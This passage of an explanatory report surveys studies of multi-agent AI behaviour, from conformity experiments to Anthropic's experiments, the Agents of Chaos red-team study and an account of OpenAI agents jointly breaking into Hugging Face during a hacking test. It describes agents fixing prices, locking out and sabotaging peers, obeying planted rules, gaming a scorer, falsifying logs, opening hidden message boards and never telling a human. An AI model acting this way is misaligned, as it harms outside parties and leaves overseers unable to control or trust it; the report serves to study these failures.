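Someone can also create a temporary majority deliberately. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents that always supported one opinion, then removed them. In the invented case above, suppose that nearly all 50 ordinary agents support A, and someone adds 15 agents that always support B. An ordinary agent now chooses A about 92% of the time instead of 99%. Each switch to B adds to its apparent support and makes the next switch a little more likely, until about 48 of the 50 support B. When the 15 stubborn agents leave, support for A is far below the 40% line, and the group stays with B.

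According to the researchers' formula, 14 stubborn agents would be slightly too few, though in a group this small, chance could make up for the shortfall. The point at which the original state disappears is called a tipping point.

In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the opinion of 50 Gemma agents about gender and biological sex. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion once the stubborn agents left, even when there were 225 of them. Measured tipping points generally agreed with the theory. For some opinions, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group was enough to tip the group.

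An attacker might need even fewer agents, because agents respond to the opinions they see, not the true number of supporters. One agent that posts ten times could have the influence of several. An attacker could also show a single agent an invented list of opinions, without involving a group. Similarly, false claims of agreement changed models' answers in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment.

De Marzo and colleagues describe their agents as "individually aligned", but they measured a group's departure from the opinion it reaches when its agents start evenly split. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" in a similar sense. Reasonable people disagree on many of these opinions, and a group that settles on the "wrong" choice between cats and dogs isn't dangerous. The experiments would be more informative about safety if the agents chose between following a user's limit and ignoring it.

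### From bare games to working systems

Agents in these games have almost no information except one another's choices. De Marzo and colleagues showed their agents a list of opinions without any reasons, and they turned reasoning off or down to a minimum in the models that offered the setting. Following the majority may be the most sensible response to so little information. Rewording the request kept the curve S-shaped but moved some opinion pairs into or out of the range where groups get stuck.

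An agent with tools can often check whether the majority is right. If a coding agent runs a program and it crashes, the crash might act like a strong preference in De Marzo's formula and leave the group with only one stable state. Neither team tested this. Tools would help less when a poor choice still works. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the shared code. That function would pass its tests, so the agents would have no reason to reconsider. The games are probably a better guide to choices like this, where agents mainly need to be consistent, than to choices that have a checkable answer.

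Roles could make conformity stronger or weaker. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes a test in which models were more likely to accept wrong answers from "scientists" or "judges" than from "kids" or "chatbots". An agent called a senior reviewer might therefore have more influence than other agents, which neither the mean-field equation nor De Marzo's formula allows for. Both also assume that every agent can meet or see every other, but an agent in a working system may interact with only two or three others.

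Letting agents talk doesn't necessarily remove the effect. When Flint and colleagues had agents give short reasons for the words they chose, groups of initially neutral agents still developed preferences, and these were still stronger in larger groups. The researchers could test only a limited range of group sizes this way, and they don't yet know whether talking agents also reverse their initial preferences.

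Each of these populations consisted of copies of a single model. A mixture might behave differently, since Qwen populations settled on "her" and GPT populations on "his". But mixing models wouldn't necessarily cancel out their preferences, because De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models tended to lean the same way across the 100 opinion pairs. This is probably because developers train them on overlapping data with similar aims.

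## What happens when agents share a workspace or a market?

The agents in those experiments only chose words or opinions. Agents that share a codebase, a server or a market can also interfere with one another, because each agent's actions change what the others can do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of experiments on this, all with the company's Claude models.

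### The same idea at the same time

In the naming game, agents converged because each one saw what others had chosen. Copies of one model can also make the same choice without seeing what the others chose. When 30 agents started work on a shared game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. Anthropic also asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, and more than half wrote either a ray tracer, which draws images by calculating the paths of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

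Identical choices can cause problems when resources are limited, though they do no harm when two stories share a title. In another experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Asking more often helps a single agent if the others ask rarely, but when they all do it, none gains an advantage and the requests clog the system.

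Suppose 30 agents each have a 5% chance of making a large losing bet. On average, 1.5 of them will make it, whether or not they choose alike. But the chance that all 30 will make it is practically zero if they choose independently, and 5% if they always choose alike. A company that could absorb two or three such losses might not survive 30.

Acting alike can sometimes help agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. Players who always act alike can only cooperate together or defect together, so they ought to cooperate. Anthropic's agents played a repeated version in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy, but under it they all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

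Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. But some clashes come from the task itself. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes agents that worked well in parallel while each could take a different failing test. When they started compiling the Linux kernel, which is one giant task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. A mixture of models might well have got stuck there too.

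### Sellers that stop competing

To test competition, Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where they all sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. If buyers always choose the cheapest seller, sellers should in theory undercut one another until the price is barely above cost. For example, if four sellers charge 14 and split 100 customers equally, each makes a profit of 25 × 4 = 100. A seller that drops its price to 13.99 gets all the customers and makes 399, at least until the others respond.

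When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had written in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

Anthropic calls this second result collusion too, but matching prices don't prove it, because sellers in fierce competition would also end up charging the same price, close to 10. Judging whether the sellers colluded requires knowing how far above 10 the prices stayed, which Anthropic doesn't report. The agreements in the private channel are much clearer evidence of collusion.

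None of these agents disobeyed its instructions, because Anthropic had told each one to maximise its own profit. But agreeing on prices with competitors is illegal in many countries, and most companies would want a sales agent to avoid it without being told.

How readily agents collude may depend on their training. Anderson describes Claude's behaviour in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic introduced training to help Claude resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds. Anthropic blamed this training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training. Because Anthropic removed both together, the result doesn't show which was responsible, but it suggests that collusion isn't an inevitable consequence of making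 models more capable.

Removing private channels may not be a reliable fix, because agents can create their own. Anderson notes that OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board during the Hugging Face incident.

### What only one agent knows

Agents can also work openly towards the same goal and still fail to combine what they know. Psychologists study this failure in people by using "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone has point to the wrong answer.

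Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know two good things about Ana. Each also knows one good thing about Ben that the others don't. Every agent therefore starts with two points for Ana and one for Ben, but together they have two for Ana and four for Ben. They will correctly choose Ben only if each agent shares what it alone knows and gives enough weight to what the others share.

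Anthropic ran 400 such discussions with each model, on decisions such as hiring, investing and buying property. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could make the decision once the information was in one place.

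If four agents each guessed by tossing a coin, the right option would get a majority (at least three votes) 5 times in 16, or about 31% of the time. The other models' scores ranged from well below that to slightly above it. The shared facts probably drew the lowest-scoring groups towards the wrong option.

Anthropic says that performance rises with the model's intelligence, though most of the increase comes from one model. It also notes that groups of people fail in similar ways. Members may never mention facts that only they know, or may stop pressing them once the others agree with each other. Anthropic doesn't report which happened more often among its agents. If the agents don't mention what only they know, asking each one to list it should help. This would help less in a group like the one in Pappu and colleagues' Moon puzzle, where the expert spoke up and the others watered down its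 advice.

Giving more weight to a lone voice is risky because that voice may be lying. In a separate test, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent didn't know that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted what honest scouts said. Newer models generally did better. When the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

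Anthropic points out that making an agent more sceptical or more trusting would improve one of these results and worsen the other. An agent that always sided with the majority would catch the lying scout but dismiss the only colleague who knew the decisive fact. Still, Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can apparently improve on both by getting better at judging when to trust a source.

### Working on the same code

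Cooperation is easier when agents don't need one another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents could share ideas on a forum, and they checked one another's findings. A separate agent then decided whether each finding was valid and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21.

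The group also used about four times as much computation, 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) compared with 6.5 million for the separate agents. The separate agents had been searching the core directories, but about half of the group's findings were elsewhere. Counting only flaws in the core directories, Anthropic found the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. This slightly understates the group's efficiency, since it includes all of the group's tokens but only half of its findings. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The group missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found, so running both methods would find more than running either one alone.

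If one agent misses a flaw, the other agents' work doesn't suffer. Building a program is harder to divide among agents because its parts depend on one another. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game. It compared five models and three sets of instructions: one let the agents form their own teams, one told them which teams to form, and one put a single agent in charge as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

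*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's experiments, argues that the agent acting as chief executive had only a role in a prompt, without the power to cancel work or control a budget. If so, the result doesn't show that a manager with real authority would be useless.

Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that others can accept into the main program. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few made it into the main program. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files.

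To measure this, Anthropic calculated how much of each file other agents had written, and gave more weight to the files in which an agent had written a larger share itself. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would have a score of

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

A few small edits to other agents' files therefore barely raise the score. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, shared a fair amount of code and still got most of its changes accepted.

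Keeping to separate files is a reasonable way to avoid conflicts, and human programmers do it too. But the work has to be divisible, and problems can stay hidden until someone puts the parts together. Even the groups with the highest acceptance rates produced bad games, so an accepted change is weak evidence that the program is any good.

### Three agents and one codebase

Giving agents separate files doesn't prevent conflict when their instructions are incompatible. Anthropic asked three agents running the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. The program could end up in only one of the languages, so each agent's progress undid the others'.

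All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others more aggressively over time. A person whose work kept disappearing might also suspect sabotage, but would probably ask a colleague about it before retaliating.

Anthropic ran this scenario 120 times with each model, for four hours each time, and sorted the runs by how they ended. A run was settled by force if one agent took away the others' access, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way out, such as standing down. Some runs never settled.

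Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually reached some outcome within two hours. About 118 of the 120 Mythos 5 runs (98%) ended in a truce. In many truces across models, agents apologised, cleaned up the damage, explained the misunderstanding and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

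The 98% figure reflects only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace, and Anthropic counted those runs as truces. On a live system, a lockout could do serious damage before it was reversed. Anthropic concluded that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

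A truce can also leave users worse off. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version would take over the codebase. The agent working in Rust, one of the three languages, expected Rust to win. In its reasoning, it called the proposal self-serving but principled, and reminded itself not to appear to pick measures that favored it. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the work their users had asked for.

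*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that the agents settled a question their users should have decided. The three requests were incompatible, so at least two users had to be disappointed. But the users might have chosen differently, perhaps because their staff knew Go and not Rust. The truces in which agents stopped and asked for a person were better aligned, even though the contest got more done.

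The commentary also notes that the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents the system privileges they used against one another. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the scenario, but doesn't describe the case. The results therefore describe what Claude models do once they are in such a conflict, but don't measure how often one arises. It would be useful to repeat the test and tell the agents at the start that others might have different instructions. If the sabotage stopped, most of it probably came from the agents misreading the situation, and a simple notice might prevent it.

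### Two weeks with six agents

Anthropic chose each scenario in advance. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues instead set up six agents in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, chat channels, file storage and permission to run commands on their own machines. The researchers made ordinary requests, pretended to be other people and looked for weaknesses.

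Many of the failures involved only one agent, such as one that gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Others arose when agents interacted. In the best-known case, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply whenever the other posted a message and to add a follow-up question, so neither had a reason to stop. They went on to design a protocol for coordinating agents, though nobody had asked them to.

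Shapira and colleagues originally reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In their revised report, they say it lasted about an hour and the agents ended it themselves. That is a much milder failure, though Flux also left a program running indefinitely to check for new messages. Earlier, the owner had panicked over another conversation that seemed endless and shut Flux down, then discovered that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

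In a shared chat channel, Flux also mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly so that the two could compare. Ash correctly worked out what was happening but didn't intervene. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

In a more worrying case, the Claude agents, Doug and Mira, reached the right conclusion through an unreliable check. They received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and chat accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story, which a researcher had made up. But they checked it by asking Andy's chat account whether he was still himself, and an impostor using that account would also have said yes.

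Each agent then took the other's agreement as further confirmation, and Mira called it "good redundancy". The second opinion added almost nothing because both agents had relied on the same account. If the theft had been real, they would have shared a false belief and been more confident in it than either would have been alone.

Agents can pass on bad instructions in the same way they pass on good advice. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added harmful rules. Ash refused about half the time, but eventually complied every time after the researcher reworded the rules. It removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. Shapira and colleagues regard this as extending the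 attacker's reach, though they don't report that the second agent obeyed the document.

In a test after the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and invented an emergency about a dangerous person. Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post failed only because Moltbook had suspended Ash's account for an unrelated reason.

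### When the agents behaved safely

Some contact between agents made them safer. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira agreed. When the two later posted summaries of their work, Doug noticed they had received the same request and warned Mira that someone was probing their systems. Mira explained its reasoning, asked Andy for guidance and announced it would refuse such requests from then on.

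Nobody had told the agents to share warnings. But Shapira and colleagues couldn't find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have followed it the next time. They also ask whether agents should be able to change one another's rules without an owner's approval. Doug's warning was welcome, but Ash's constitution reached another agent in much the same way.

In another case, a researcher tried to get an agent to post a message instructing other agents to give away information and spread a false story. The agent decoded the hidden part of the message and refused. It kept refusing when the researcher tried other approaches, including instructions inside an image and false claims of authority.

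Doug also taught Mira how to download research papers. Mira's first attempts failed because the website required visitors to prove they were human. Doug suggested several ways around this, and a different link to the same site worked. On the project's website, Shapira and colleagues count six cases of safe behaviour alongside ten vulnerabilities. They object to calling the safe cases "failed experiments" because the agents did the right thing.

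### What can the two studies measure?

The ten vulnerabilities and six safe cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example. Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, and the team didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. If an attack works 5% of the time and twenty people each try it once, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Readers therefore can't tell from the published case whether the attack works 5% of the time or nearly every time.

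The agents were also easier to attack than they needed to be. They ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools and chat services. Its developers advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent, but the study deliberately allowed this. People prompted most of the agents' actions, so these cases are weaker evidence about what groups of agents do when left alone.

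Anthropic's repeated tests can give rates, at least for a particular scenario. With 400 discussions per model, chance would typically shift a result of 85% by no more than about 3.5 percentage points, so luck can't explain Mythos 5's lead in pooling facts. But some of Anthropic's most striking figures lack this support, such as the 2.4 million requests, which came from a single run. Anthropic also tested only its own models and, according to the commentary, published no formal paper or code. *Agents of Chaos* covers models from two developers and makes its chat records available, but it has no repeated trials.

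The exploratory cases could suggest scenarios for controlled tests. For example, researchers could send the email about the stolen account many times, to single agents and to pairs, and make the theft real in half of the trials. If pairs made more mistakes than single agents, or were more confident in their mistakes, that would show the second agent was making things worse.

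## What has happened in real systems?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together for days and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability at the time, but nobody had told them to work together or to break in. Researchers set up the groups in the experiments described so far, whereas this group formed by itself, so there was no comparison group of agents working alone.

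Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, along with a longer technical report.

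### A test that many agents couldn't pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks unintentionally can't be done this way. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 are 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

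OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. On the evening of July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a shared message board. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

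Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

This mistake persisted partly because of the board. When the agent that started it passed its work to a successor, it described the scorer as strict, and the successor organised other agents around that description. The result resembles an information cascade, although agents could also read the paper themselves, and the published version of the test does include the check. The mistake was reasonable for one agent to make, but the group made its consequences much worse.

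### How the agents divided the work

The successor had the same task as the first agent but a much larger budget. It reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". During its active periods, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Within a day, a group of equal agents had an orchestrator that no one had appointed.

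The agents also developed rules. An agent could claim a job as its owner, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared job stopped responding, so another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause, much like the Claude agents that shared a codebase in Anthropic's experiments.

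Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, or end its run. Some agents recruited volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. One recruiter told a reluctant volunteer that the information it would gain "saves hundreds". Another volunteer still had a very large budget but agreed to stop early after its peers urged it to. An early volunteer went silent right after its experiment, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

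Many of the agents that volunteered for these sacrifices believed they had little left to lose, because they had already seen their flag and thought the scorer would disqualify them for it. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment backed out of its own attempt after judging the risk to its task too high. Still, Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared discoveries even when this didn't clearly help their own tasks, and saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing.

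### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Early on July 11, one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed that it worked. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had been taking part in efforts against the company. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it, most of them quickly. About 700 took part over the whole period. OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

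To identify the agents' motives, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
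| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a main motive. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because records of earlier attempts could help with either goal. The figures are rough because the researchers had no time to check the AI system's labels carefully.

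On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to harm Hugging Face. Hägele and colleagues predicted that future failures would look like industrial accidents, but hundreds of agents pursuing the same unwanted result for days looks more like the reward hacking that their experiments left out. The incident provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but trained for persistence and for working with other agents.

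### They knew it was out of bounds

The agents often recognised that they were doing something their task didn't allow. One noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was a legitimate part of the test.

Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another that kept using its illegitimate access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI quotes two agents that withdrew, and says some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

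In one case, an agent considered sending a dataset's owner a polite email to request access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent complied. The vetoing agent used the name 38148C, as did the agent that had found the way into Hugging Face, so it apparently objected to manipulating a person but not to breaking in.

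No agent told a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others thought they had no way to reach anyone, though they didn't look for one. In other cases, agents raised their concerns with the board, as if it were in charge.

### What did the group add?

We would need to know what the same agents would have done alone to answer this properly. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a very long run. One reason to believe them is that a lone agent can't learn from an experiment that ends its own run, but in a group the other agents can. An agent that is running out of budget can also pass its notes to one that isn't.

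This is the investigators' judgement, not a measurement. When Anthropic compared agents working together with agents working separately to search the same code for flaws, both used computation about equally efficiently. Anderson argues that coordination probably matters more in a real attack, because agents working in parallel can do more before the defenders respond.

The group may also have made its members more willing to misbehave. In the clearest example, an agent wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and that its instructions didn't cover the company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI presents the case as an example of agents failing to distrust goals that come from other agents. The agent's behaviour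 changed after the message, which makes this better evidence of influence than the remark about peers doing it. An agent that mentions its peers might only be justifying something it would have done anyway.

The jump in participation from 20% to over 90% is harder to interpret because it came after the attack had started working, which would have given even an agent that cared only about its own score more reason to join. Far more agents wanted information about the scorer than had an assignment or wanted to help others, so most of them probably joined because the group had found something useful, not because of social pressure. The group still influenced them, since hundreds of agents could use what one had discovered.

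The group may not be responsible for everything the agents did. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Such agents may have been easier to persuade than a random sample of agents, because the group gave them an excuse for what they were already doing.

OpenAI also wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests from customers and, Anderson notes, used models that were less likely to refuse. The systems that monitor agents' reasoning weren't running either. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce this more than a hundredfold. It calls similar experiments with its coding product preliminary. If the reduction holds up, the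 test conditions explain much of what happened.

The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it has improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so this is an easier test than detecting a new one.

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could run the same tasks in a sealed copy of the system, let agents see one another's messages in half of the runs, and count how many agents try to leave the test environment. Repeating this with solvable tasks would show how many of these attempts come from giving agents work they can't finish.

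### Did their training teach them to collaborate?

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents, which exchange information through an official tool. When the company reviewed its training records after the incident, it found rare cases of agents without that tool communicating in other ways. It believes this behaviour began in multi-agent training, where working with others helps agents succeed. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI says training then reinforced the behaviour.

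According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training models as subagents was an important reason they deferred to other agents. This is plausible, because a subagent is supposed to do what the orchestrator's message asks, and one that demanded proof of authority every time would be slow and annoying. An agent that found an assignment on the board was in a similar position, except that the sender was a stranger with a different task. An OpenAI researcher gave Wijk and colleagues a similar explanation, but their agreement with the company excluded the question from their investigation.

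There is still little evidence that subagent training affects how often a model accepts work from a stranger. A trend within one training run can't show which part of the training caused it. It would help to train two versions of a model, with and without subagent training, and compare how often each accepts such work.

The incident's history suggests that leaving messages was a habit rather than a single lucky discovery. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. In late June, staff linked another alert to agents using a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, engineers rebuilt the affected system after an outage, wiping the messages. The people leading the response didn't understand what the messages meant. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents had a new board the next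 day. The internal model had trained while an earlier board existed, so its agents may already have learned to look for one another.

Anderson expects groups that form in this way to have more ambitious goals than typical agents, because an agent with a modest goal can often achieve it alone, while one with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit help. He calls the evidence from this incident mixed. Agents mostly sought out others after getting stuck, but the group never pursued anything more ambitious than passing its test. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and begun collecting access and credentials that might be useful to everyone. This widened the range of things they were prepared to do, but Wijk and colleagues' figures suggest that most were still thinking about the scorer.

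### Contact between separate tests

Agents from another developer have also contacted each other when they were supposed to work separately. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson, copies of the model coordinated with agents in other test runs and used accounts that other agents had created. Mythos 5 also pressured the maintainer of an open-source project during an attempted attack on real software.

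Anderson considers this less serious than the Hugging Face incident. He doesn't say how many runs or agents were involved, so we can't tell from his account whether Mythos 5 is more or less prone to this behaviour than OpenAI's models. His account does make it less likely that the behaviour is peculiar to one company's training, although he suspects that Anthropic also trains its models as subagents.

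People can also organise agents to do harm. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group divided its work among copies of Claude.

### From one incident to a rate

One well-documented incident is enough to show that agents launched separately can join up, but estimating how often they do requires knowing how many had the chance. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then no more than about 6% of the agents in OpenAI's test used the board, and that was an unusual test with many impossible tasks and few protections. The 90% that joined the attack were 90% of the agents on the board at the time, which excludes any that never found it or had already left.

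The 700 attackers also aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a company runs 40 large tests, with the same average number of attackers per test in two scenarios. In the first, every test produces 17 or 18 agents that attack an outsider, so the company discovers the problem in its first test. In the second, 39 tests produce none and one produces 700 because the agents find one another, so the company could easily miss the problem until that attack happens. If misbehaviour spreads between agents, as it did in the laboratory experiments on self-spreading ideas, many tests without an attack are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

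After two visits to OpenAI, the three investigators had about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. A third visit raised this to a bit over 90%. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand, but warn that these agents made mistakes, and may have described the attackers too charitably or exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated.

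Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but neither account reconciles them.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues say they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge making some judgement calls with the aim of not discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded two questions that would need answers in order to estimate the risk: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

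The public record probably misses less visible cases. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until four days later, after an alert about other activity. If the agents had only traded answers among themselves, no outside company would have had anything to report.

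## Do better models or better team design close the gap?

Shen and colleagues found that most of the ethical gap between a team and a single agent disappeared when they replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, so a better model can sometimes fix a group failure. Developers could also combine models from different companies, penalise agents that break rules, or train models specifically to work in groups. Penalties have the clearest experimental support so far, but that support comes only from a simulated market with two firms.

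### Abler models make more similar mistakes

In many teams, one agent checks another's work. This helps only if the checker doesn't make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. (This is a different Kim from the one who compared arrangements of agents.) On a leaderboard of 71 models, with four options per question, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

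More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and about 7 on the other. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no connection between them.

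In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity across all questions, including those the models got right. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the measure corrects for chance agreement with the same formula as Cohen's kappa, which Cemri and colleagues used to compare their annotators. Chance agreement is how often two models as accurate as those being compared would agree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and would share a wrong answer 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓), for a total of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it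 distinguishes a confident answer from a near guess.

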